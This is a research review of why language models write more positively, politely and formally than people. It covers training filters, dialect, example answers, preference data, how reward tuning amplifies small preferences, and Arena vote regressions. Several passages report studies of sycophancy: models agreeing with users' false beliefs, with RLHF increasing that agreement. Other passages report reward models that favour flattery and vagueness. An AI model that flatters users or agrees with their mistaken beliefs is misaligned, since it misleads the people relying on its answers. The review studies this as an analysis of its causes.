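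These shares do not show which comment sections a filter keeps. Wettig and colleagues also copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose the pages within each category at random. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's, so DCLM-fasttext's gain depends much more on which individual pages it selects. Given its reference collection, it may well select the comments that read most like a chatbot's answers. A base model could then learn some of a chatbot's style from pages that people wrote. *AboutMe* (2024), an earlier study of filters, found that what counts as "quality" depends on the reference texts, and that the choice of these texts favours some topics and social roles over others.

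The evidence on dialect is more consistent. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 corpora for African American English and found it in 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb selected for educational content. Of the 16 filters tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

The bluntest filter studied is a block list, which removes any page containing one of a set of mostly obscene words. In the C4 corpus, it reduced the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number in African American English by 37%. This is the most direct evidence that filtering removes swearing, a marker of conversational text, and it shows that filtering can also remove a disproportionate share of the text in a dialect.

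These figures are only indirect evidence about informality, because African American English is not an informal style. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of African American speech than tweets or song lyrics, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the shortage is due more to the scarcity of such transcripts online than to filtering.

The quality of the remaining text may explain why models exaggerate the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the classifier identified in C4 shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. Native speakers who examined texts with features of the dialect judged that 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. A model trained on such material might well overuse "ain't" and underuse the rest of the grammar, as Dunlap and McCoy observed.

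### The positivity of human language

Positivity could have an even simpler source in human language itself, which is biased toward the positive according to the Pollyanna hypothesis (Boucher and Osgood, 1969). Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, using 24 corpora in ten languages, including books, news, tweets, subtitles and song lyrics. They took about 10,000 of the most common words in each language and paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral, collecting 50 ratings per word. The median word was rated above neutral in every corpus.

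The hypothesis can mean that a language has more positive words than negative ones, or that people use the positive ones more often. *Positivity of the English language* (2011) separated the two and found that positive words strongly outnumber negative ones in English, but that common words are at most slightly more positive than rare ones. It also criticized earlier research, including a comparison of just seven pairs of adjectives, for relying on too little data.

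The main weakness of this method is that people rated words in isolation, so the ratings describe a vocabulary better than what people say with it. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that texts can be negative overall, and the average rating falls below neutral in parts of the novels they analysed, which include *Moby Dick*. They also note that earlier studies of isolated words had reached conflicting results.

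Even if people do favor positive words, as the Pollyanna hypothesis holds, that bias cannot by itself explain a positivity shift. The bias is measured against the middle of a rating scale, while the shift is measured against human text, and a model that imitated people perfectly would be exactly as positive as they are. In the study of Bangladesh by Prama and colleagues, the hypothesis might explain why people's answers scored above the neutral 5, but not why the models' answers scored even higher.

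Pretraining could still produce a gap in two ways. The training text may be more cheerful than the human text in the comparison, for example if product pages are compared with messages to friends. The way a model chooses words can also exaggerate a small bias. Many systems use a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even likelier when it is below 1. Suppose a model gives a positive word a probability of 55% and a negative alternative 45%. A temperature of 0.7 raises both probabilities to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them, which increases the positive word's probability to 57%. This change is too small for temperature alone to make neutral text cheerful.

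The evidence from base models is mixed. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, from −50 to +50. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B averaged about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, although people in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally. This suggests that one kind of positive bias can exist before post-training. However, Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary, and it concerns ratings of feelings about money rather than prose.

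In the experiment with *New Yorker* fiction, however, the base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did. The web contains a lot of anger (people are more vicious online than face to face, according to the Schneier on Security essay), so there is little reason to expect pretraining alone to make a model pleasant.

### Text from earlier models

Recent pretraining corpora also contain text from other models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive used in many training corpora. After correcting for AI detector errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited by August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. They conclude that earlier models increasingly shape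 the style of newer ones, although they measured only the web pages and did not train any models on them.

AI-generated text online may be more positive than the text it replaces. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The study used monthly samples of English-language sites from August 2022 to May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. It found that more AI text was associated with more positive sentiment, but found no significant evidence that AI text reduced stylistic diversity.

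The link between AI text and positive sentiment may partly reflect who uses AI. Visokay and colleagues found the highest share of AI text, 27.5%, among the least connected sites. Many of these sites belong to small businesses and local organizations, and a roofing company's website, for example, would be upbeat whether or not AI wrote it.

A more serious problem for this explanation is that ChatGPT-3.5 already used more words for caring and helping than people did in the dialogues Sandler and colleagues studied. It was trained before ChatGPT's writing had spread across the web, so it cannot have learned this from that writing. The style must first have come from somewhere else, though text from earlier models may preserve or strengthen it in later ones.

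### The example answers

Example answers could pass on a style more directly than web pages do. Specialists, members of online forums or other chatbots may write these answers. Any instructions the writers receive also matter, because a request for friendly answers could put a friendly phrase into thousands of examples.

In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested how much the source of the answers matters. For questions that already had human answers, they had chatbots write two alternatives, one that rewrote the human answer while keeping its meaning and one written without seeing it. They then fine-tuned the same base model separately on each set of answers.

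The chatbots' answers were much more uniform than people's. Among answers to programming questions, scores on a measure of vocabulary diversity had a spread of 24.2 for people and 8.1 for GPT-3.5. The human writers varied their sentence structure and punctuation, while GPT-3.5 often used the same bullet points and linking phrases.

Training on the more uniform answers also gave better results. The table shows the scores after fine-tuning. The first column is the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four programming languages. The second is the percentage of general questions on which a judge preferred the tuned model's answer to GPT-4's, adjusted for answer length.

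| Source of the example answers | Programming | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting people's answers | 29.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5, answering directly | 31.0 | 5.7 |

Another chatbot judged the answers to the general questions, and it may have favoured those that resembled its own. That cannot explain the programming results, which came from running the code. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use answers from existing models, and a model that learns from them will tend to inherit their form. They need not use many examples. When the researchers selected the most consistent ones, 0.7% of a dataset was enough in the best case to match the results of training on all of it.

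*SCAR* measured features such as sentence length and punctuation rather than sentiment or politeness, so it shows how a style can pass from one model to another but not that the style is warm. The smallest OLMo-2 model wrote its sympathetic reply before any preference tuning, which hints that warmth can already appear at this stage.

### Is the training text enough?

Base models mostly do not show the shift in English prose, so pretraining text alone does not explain all of it. The base versions of Llama 3 were, if anything, more conversational than people. Llama's underuse of swearing and chatty words appeared mainly after tuning, so the base model could still produce those words despite filtering.

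This test is slightly biased against the explanation, because each base model had about 500 words of human text to continue and could imitate its style. A podcast passage, for example, contains plenty of contractions to copy. The make-up of the training corpus may matter more when a model has only a description of the situation and no example of the register to imitate.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used prompts of that kind. They had seven tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, write conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports. Each prompt described the topic and setting without quoting the human text. The researchers then measured Biber's 67 features and calculated a distance between the human and model texts in each register:

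distance = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

Texts are similar here if they use the 67 features at similar rates. The distance would be close to zero if human texts resembled model texts as much as they resembled each other. Two samples of human texts differed by at most about 0.0025. Every model exceeded that in every register, and the distances were generally much larger for conversation than for how-to articles. All seven models wrote conversations that were less "involved" than real ones. Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

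Pretraining text fits the loss of informality better than it fits the other two changes. Models do worst at spontaneous talk, which is also what their training text lacks most. But this match does not establish the cause, since all seven models had been through post-training. Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The story prompt, for example, started the model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is how an assistant would begin, not a person on a writing forum.

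Nieth and colleagues offer three hypotheses about what causes the differences between models, but their experiment tests none of them directly. One is that training on model-written text does not necessarily make a model's registers less human. Qwen and Apertus were both among the closest to human writing, although their training differed. Qwen's developers used model-written text in pretraining and also trained the models to imitate stronger ones, while Apertus was not trained to imitate another model. If this hypothesis is right, a model need not inherit the style of earlier models.

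Large and small models from the same developer resembled each other, so the paper's second hypothesis is that each model family has its own stable style. That style could come from the data, the model's design or the tuning.

A third possibility is that instruction tuning itself shifts the style. Apertus was tuned on about 4 million examples and Llama 3.3 on more than 10 million, and Apertus was closer to human writing in four of the five registers. The exception was conversation, where a loss of informality should be easiest to see. The two models also differ in many ways besides the number of examples.

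## What preference data and reward models favour

Preference tuning could change a model's tone even if its earlier training text was neutral, because it rewards some answers over others. If judges choose the warmer or more polished of two answers slightly more often, training can make the model write that way regularly. Supporting this explanation requires evidence that judges favour such answers and that their choices affect how the tuned model writes. There is much more evidence on the first point than on the second.

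### How tuning enlarges a small preference

If training worked perfectly, the reward in RLHF and the penalty for drifting from the starting model would together give each answer this probability:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence. DPO is designed to reach the same result.

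Suppose that judges prefer a warm answer to a plain one 62% of the time. In the reward model's formula, this corresponds to a gap of ln(62/38), or about 0.5 points. Suppose also that 40% of the starting model's answers are warm, so that the odds of a warm answer are 40 to 60. Tuning multiplies those odds by e^(0.5/β), with the following results:

| Penalty β | Warm answers after tuning |
|---|---|
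| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

With the weakest penalty, plain answers almost disappear, although judges preferred them 38% of the time. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a minority with different tastes. The percentages are only illustrative, because the penalty strength, β, differs between developers and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

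In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result. The change in how often a model shows a trait equals the covariance between the trait and e^(reward/β) across the starting model's answers, divided by Z. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers with the trait have a higher average e^(reward/β) than its answers without it.

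The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the trait. Tuning can change a trait's frequency most when the trait appears in about half of the model's answers, and almost not at all when it appears in nearly all or nearly none. With β at 0.5 and the same reward gap, a trait found in 2% of answers would rise only to about 5%. The same limit applies in Kou and colleagues' study, where matching of informal requests was already low before preference tuning.

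Training can make a trait more common even when answers with that trait get a lower average reward. Suppose nine out of ten warm answers to a request beat a plain answer 60% of the time, and the tenth contains a tasteless joke and wins only 1% of the time. The joke's score is so low that warm answers get a slightly lower average reward than plain ones. With β at 0.5, the share of warm answers would still rise from 40% to about 57%, because training makes the answer with the joke very rare and the other nine more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward determines whether a trait becomes more or less common only when the pressure from the reward is weak.

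All of this describes an ideal case. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and real training only approximates the formula.

### A test with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They added a mistaken suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models.

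The reward models gave correction a higher average reward than agreement on most of the questions, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40%.

The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward models favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. The researchers had measured the reward gaps on a different model's answers, so the gaps predicted sycophancy in new answers. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned version.

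Sycophancy is separate from tone, since a model can agree coldly or correct someone warmly. But the theorem applies to any trait that can be scored, including warmth, formality and the number of exclamation marks. The experiment is good evidence that selecting answers by reward moves behaviour in the direction of the reward gap, but it does not show whether that gap favours a warm or formal tone.

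Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may choose agreement because it feels supportive and saves face, even when they don't share the user's belief. If they are right, sycophancy and warmth have a common source. They also conjecture that the bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the request judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief, but they tested neither idea.

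### Do judges choose warmer answers?

Bian and colleagues found that simulated chatrooms were more positive than human chats, and looked for the cause in two preference datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback. In both, the preferred answers had more positive sentiment on average than the others, and the gap was larger in PRISM. People scored the answers in PRISM and a model scored those in UltraFeedback, so human and model raters both seem to favour more positive answers.

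The comparison is loose, however. Bian and colleagues counted every answer scored above the middle of the scale as preferred, which includes 71% of the answers in PRISM and 76% in UltraFeedback. They did not compare answers to the same request, so a low-scoring answer may be gloomier simply because the request was about a gloomy subject. With more than 100,000 answers in each dataset, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. Length is also a problem, because it affects the study's VADER scores and judges tend to prefer longer answers.

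Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared pairs of answers to the same request, which removes the difference in subject. For each pair, a Gemini model decided which answer was politer, friendlier, more formal and so on, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then checked how often the human judges had chosen that answer. They used three datasets:

- MultiPref, in which experts and non-experts judged about 10,000 pairs.
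- A sample of 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers.
- PRISM, which consists of about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judges chose the answer with more of each trait, leaving out pairs in which neither answer had more. A figure of 50% would mean the judges were indifferent to the trait. The percentages are calculated from the agreement scores that Findeis and colleagues report.

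| The answer that was ... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| politer | 71 | 51 | 63 |
| friendlier | 71 | 53 | 62 |
| more empathetic | 73 | 54 | 64 |
| more enthusiastic | 73 | 59 | 56 |
| more optimistic | 70 | 58 | 64 |
| more formal | 62 | 53 | 65 |
| more casual | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| more verbose | 68 | 58 | 64 |

The judges in MultiPref clearly tended to choose the warmer answer. This tendency was somewhat weaker in PRISM, where participants also liked formal language and disliked casual language. Arena voters were almost indifferent to politeness. The two answers differed in politeness in 42% of their pairs, so a lack of polite answers doesn't explain this result.

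Arena voters' dislike of refusals could be hiding a mild preference for politeness. A refusal often begins with an apology, and in this dataset the answer that refused lost about 87% of the time. But refusals made a difference in only 7% of the pairs. Even if the labelling model had labelled every refusal as the politer answer, politer answers would have won only about 58% of the remaining pairs, well below the figure for MultiPref.

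A trait can have a high percentage but decide few choices if few pairs differ in it. Findeis and colleagues therefore also calculate a "strength" from −1 to 1, which multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs where the trait applies. In MultiPref, politeness has a strength of 0.14, because only about a third of the pairs differed in politeness. Verbosity has a strength of 0.34, because nearly all of them differed in length. Casual language has a strength of 0.01, since it applied to 7% of the pairs.

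Length could explain part of the apparent preference for warmth. A longer answer has more room for thanks, encouragement and concern, and judges in all three datasets preferred the more verbose answer. The percentages don't correct for length.

The labelling also makes the rows for politeness and casual language less reliable than their precise percentages suggest. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand to check the Gemini model. When both thought politeness applied to a pair, they always agreed on which answer was politer, but they agreed hardly more than chance on whether it applied at all. In a separate comparison of newer models with GPT-4o, the researchers repeated the labelling with a Claude model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much politer than GPT-4o according to the Gemini labels (a strength of 0.47), but less polite according to the Claude labels (−0.22). The Gemini and Claude labels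 also differed widely on how casual GPT-5.1 was, but gave Gemini 2.5 Pro similar scores for enthusiasm (0.36 and 0.45).

Using models as judges may strengthen some of these preferences. GPT-4 Turbo judged the same MultiPref pairs as people, and its choices favoured formal language with a strength of 0.17, compared with 0.10–0.13 for the four sets of human judgments. It also favoured verbose answers slightly more than any of the human groups did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that model judges follow simpler rules than people, which would make their choices easier to predict from a list of traits. Developers who replace human judges with a model may therefore unintentionally get a somewhat more formal assistant.

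### Forum readers and assistant users

Findeis and colleagues chose their traits in advance, so they could find only the preferences they had thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives its features from the data instead.

Their method first converts both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference using on average four of 32 features. A language model reads a few examples of each feature and gives it a name, such as "uses informal language or slang". The researchers discard names that don't fit new examples. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

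They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and programming. The table lists some of the features related to tone and the change in the chance of winning for each, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete advice | +10 |
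| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Serious tone without humour | −12 |

The Reddit data consist of people's comments, with the winner determined by the votes of readers, who tended to favour slang. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, people chose between an AI assistant's replies and tended to favour a neutral tone.

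Each dataset has its own list of features, so Movva and colleagues also had a model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamation marks and emojis, but PRISM's judges disliked that tone more than any other feature in the comparison. Findeis and colleagues found the same contrast between Arena and PRISM with a different method, which makes it more credible.

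Forum readers and assistant users may both judge an answer by how well it suits the situation. A joke under a Reddit post is part of the entertainment, but someone who asks an assistant about a religious dispute may well find a joke irritating. If so, tuning on assistant data would teach a model a register that suits requests to an assistant. That register becomes a problem when people ask the same model to write a text to a friend, a situation that such data may hardly cover.

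Developers often mix several datasets for preference tuning. Movva and colleagues warn that contradictory preferences in such a mixture may cancel out or change the model in unexpected ways, because standard methods don't represent disagreement between judges. A model could learn to joke only where jokes are welcome if the requests show which situation it is in, but otherwise it will tend to learn the average of the conflicting preferences.

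Individual judges disagree too. In Community Alignment, where many people judged enough answers to show their individual preferences, answers in continuous prose were 48 points less likely to win than answers with lists. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the judges preferred prose. Training on a single reward score would teach the model to give those judges lists as well.

### Tone has to vary before judges can choose it

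A preference dataset can teach a model about informality only if the answers in some pairs differ in how informal they are. Movva and colleagues call the ways answers differ "measurable preferences" and the preferences shown in the judges' choices "expressed preferences".

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the preferences recorded in a dataset depend on where the answers come from. Both asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM collected answers from 21 models, which differed in style, tone and how often they declined to answer. Community Alignment had one model write several answers reflecting different values, so the answers differed in what they recommended (luxury or budget travel, for instance) but much less in style. As a result, judges who would have preferred a chattier answer in Community Alignment rarely had the chance to pick one.

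One reason casual language has so little weight in the audits may be that few pairs differed in it, only 7% in MultiPref and 17% in PRISM. If developers generate the answers with models that have already lost most of their informality, judges can't restore it by choosing between those answers, even if they prefer it.

### Courtesy that wins nothing

HH-RLHF provides the clearest evidence against a general preference for warmth. Answers that expressed affirmation or good wishes were no more likely to win than others of the same length, and explicitly offering help raised the chance of winning by only one point. Answers with substantive advice were 6 points more likely to win than answers with a brief, enthusiastic affirmation.

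Some kinds of courtesy did matter in the same data. A closing question such as "Anything else?" raised an answer's chances of being preferred by 8 points, and failing to acknowledge the user's thanks lowered them by 5. The judges seem to have expected basic politeness without giving extra credit for cheerfulness.

However, the features give an incomplete picture of HH-RLHF. When predicting the judges' choices, they achieved only 30% of the improvement over guessing that Movva and colleagues got from a reward model trained on the same data, compared with 93% for Chatbot Arena. The method looks only at the answers, so the HH-RLHF features could easily miss a preference for warmth that depends on the request, such as for sympathy after bad news but not after a question about printers.

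In Community Alignment, judges favoured optimism, but answers that focused on emotions, empathy and mental well-being were 5 points less likely to win. Answers that did not emphasize community or social ties were 20 points more likely to win. The dataset appears to reward positive language and discourage one kind of social language.

Judges may have rejected talk of community because it was irrelevant to the request, rather than because they disliked it. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although most of the judges described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability often had little to do with the request. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Movva and colleagues point out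 that a model trained on such choices could learn to avoid a subject even where it matters. Such a model might, for example, leave friends and neighbours out of a letter about a street party.

### What reward models add

A reward model learns from a limited number of choices and has to generalize from them, so it can develop preferences that the judges didn't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and compared preference models' choices with people's.

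The preference models chose the answer with more of a given feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. On average across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36).

The researchers then trained the preference models on more examples, in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the rejected one. This reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little effect on their general performance. The result shows that preference data can change how strongly the models favour these features. But none of the five features is warmth, and only jargon and perhaps structure have much to do with formality.

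*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and mainstream American English. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often, on average, for the African American English texts. They also frequently gave those texts lower scores, and favoured replies in mainstream American English even when the user had written in African American English. These results agree with Kou and colleagues' results on preference tuning but, like the evidence on training filters, are only indirect evidence about informality.

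Movva and colleagues used refusals to test how much a small number of choices can shape a reward model. Among Arena voters, an answer that refused was 31 points less likely to win, and voters often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test reached 46%, compared with 9% for a model trained on the original choices and 25% for guessing. Its performance on other tests stayed about the same.

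This experiment can show causation, not just correlation, because the researchers changed the choices themselves. Researchers could test tone the same way, by reversing the choice in pairs where the friendlier answer won. That would show only what the reward model had learned. To show that a chatbot becomes friendlier or less friendly as a result, they would also need to tune a language model.

### Words that judges like

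Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to connecting judges' choices with a model's style. They studied words that models are known to overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". They compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after learning from human feedback, and identified words that were much more common in the later version.

They then imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with them, which is what one would expect if feedback had caused the model's increased use of such words.

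This evidence is not proof, because the participants were not the people who had judged answers for Meta and may have had different tastes. The two versions of Llama also differ in supervised fine-tuning, so the example answers could have introduced the words before anyone compared two answers. Still, unlike the audits of preference data, the study covers both the model and the judges for the same feature. Hardly anyone would use "delve" in a text to a friend, and the word is neither cheerful nor especially kind, so the result is more relevant to polish than to warmth.

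It also suggests how people can end up with a style that irritates them. A judge comparing two answers may see "intricate" once and think that the writer has a good vocabulary. Tuning on such choices can then make the word more common, and a user who sees it in every second answer will probably find it irritating.

### From judges' choices to a model's tone

Both audits note that their results are correlations, so judges may choose friendly answers because those answers are also longer, more accurate or better organized. Findeis and colleagues found, for example, that the labelling model tended to mark answers with more structured formatting as more factually correct.

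The judges' reasons may have little effect on what the tuned model learns. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if that feature did not cause the judges' choices. But the reasons matter to anyone who wants to change the result, because telling judges to ignore friendliness will not help if they already do.

A correlation in preference data doesn't reliably predict how a model trained on it will change. Movva and colleagues analysed the Tülu 3 mixture, the preference data that the Allen Institute for AI prepared for its Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Answers with a serious tone and no humour were 12 points less likely to win. Yet in Kou and colleagues' study, the same model matched informal users less after preference tuning than before. Both results can be true, since an answer can be playful and still use standard English.

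The audits suggest that preference tuning on data such as MultiPref should make a model noticeably warmer, but in the *New Yorker* experiment warmth rose only slightly during preference tuning. However, the model in that experiment was writing fiction rather than answering a user, and OLMo's preference data may have differed from the datasets in the audits.

A direct test would tune three copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model on different preference data. The first copy would use the original data. The second would use data in which warmer and plainer answers of equal length and quality are preferred equally often, and the third would use data in which the plainer answers are preferred. If the copies differed in positivity, politeness or contractions, the preference data would have caused the difference. The OLMo and Tülu models and their preference data are public, so anyone with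 enough computing time could run this experiment.

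## Leaderboards, user ratings and deliberate choices of tone

Developers can still choose between tones after preference tuning. They often train several versions of a model and then decide which one to release. They can compare the versions by votes on a public leaderboard, by their own users' reactions, or by their own idea of how a chatbot should sound. The third explanation is that developers select a particular tone, either because it wins votes and keeps users or because they want it themselves.

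The commercial version of this explanation requires evidence that users favor a particular tone and that developers respond to that preference. The best data on users' preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a voting website whose votes also serve as preference data.

### How votes become scores

The Arena calculates its scores with the same formula as a reward model, except that each score belongs to a model instead of a single answer. A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes. These scores mix what the answers say with how they say it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site at the time, describes an attempt to separate the two by adding features of the answers to the regression:

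P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The group divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. It then normalized the results to make the features comparable.

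The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the style of each model's answers varies. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length instead of counting them toward the model's score.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. The table shows how the controls changed some models' ranks.

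| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Grok-2 mini fell twelve places, so a model's position could depend largely on how its answers look. However, none of these features measures tone.

### Adding tone and emojis

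*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added tone and the number of emojis to the same regression. A Gemini model labelled the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation and was told to ignore how pleasant the subject was. The labels ran from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful). The table gives the coefficients with and without the earlier controls for length and formatting.

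| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but the coefficients for the two positive tones shrink, one by about a third and the other by almost half, when the regression also includes length and formatting. Part of the apparent preference for cheerfulness is therefore a preference for longer, more heavily formatted answers. If one unit of each feature is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalization, a one-unit advantage in very positive tone raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 50.7%, while the same advantage in length raises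 it to 55.9%.

The coefficients may understate how much tone matters when two answers clearly differ in it, because this kind of scaling gives rare labels small coefficients. In a direct count, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and beat negative ones 78% of the time. But this count doesn't adjust for which model wrote each answer or how long the answer was, so it probably overstates the effect of tone.

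Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some visitors had asked for insults, with requests such as "Roast me". The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, so voters did not seem to reward them beyond the cheerful tone that often accompanies them.

With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. The controls include length and formatting, so tone may explain only part of these changes.

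### Why the regression cannot settle causation

As in the audits of preference data, cheerful answers may win because they are better in some way that the analysis leaves out. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an older copy of the same article, for example, the "negative" sample answer has a lecturing tone but also gives the wrong solution to a puzzle. It says that a girl whose three brothers have two sisters each has seven sisters, when she has one. The "neutral" sample lists nine words when the user asked for ten. Voters might have rejected either answer for its mistake rather than its tone.

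Two samples are too few to show how often this happens. But if models sound less friendly when they make mistakes, or more confident and upbeat when they answer correctly, the coefficient for tone will include some of the effect of correctness. LMSYS gives a similar example for length, where an answer that explains its reasoning is both longer and more likely to be right.

A randomized trial could settle whether a cheerful tone affects votes. Researchers would rewrite the same answer in a cheerful and a plain tone, check that the content and length had not changed, and show voters one version or the other at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials on length and formatting.

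### The demand for cheerful answers

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, treated Arena votes as economists treat purchases. In Caoui's model, an answer's value to the voter depends on its style, the abilities of the language model that wrote it and chance. The voter picks the more valuable answer, or rejects both if neither is good enough. Unlike the Arena's own regressions, Caoui's model lets tastes differ from person to person and request to request.

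The main analysis uses about 85,000 votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. In the simplest version, a positive tone adds 0.177 to an answer's value compared with a neutral one, enough to win about 54% of the time against an otherwise identical answer. When tastes can vary between people and requests, the average effect falls to 0.054, a win rate of about 51%. People value a positive tone less in answers about programming, where it may count against an answer.

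People's tastes vary widely around this small average. Caoui assumes that tastes follow a bell curve and estimates a standard deviation of 0.432 for positive tone. The mean is 0.054, so about 55% of people would prefer a positive answer to a typical request and 45% a neutral one. Tastes vary even more for emojis, with a mean of 0.093 and a standard deviation of 1.176, so about 53% of people would like them and 47% would not. A company that gives everyone the same cheerful default therefore gains little on average and gives a large minority a style they would rather not have.

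The average effect of emojis is slightly positive in Caoui's study and slightly negative in the Arena's own regression, by Chen and colleagues. Caoui recorded whether an answer contained any emoji, while Chen and colleagues counted emojis and had a separate label for very enthusiastic answers, which probably captured much of the emojis' effect.

A negative tone lowered an answer's value to voters by 0.337, about six times as much as a positive tone raised it. Tentative language, such as "this might help", lowered it by 0.215. A model under pressure to win votes could therefore become more positive just by expressing less criticism and doubt. The same pressure would discourage polite hedging, so the model would not necessarily become more polite.

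Answers changed in the direction that voters favoured. Between the two periods, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and tentative answers became rarer. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta tended to be more upbeat than their predecessors, even after Caoui adjusted for the subject of the request. Anthropic's models hardly changed in this respect. All four companies faced the same voters, so the votes alone cannot determine a model's tone.

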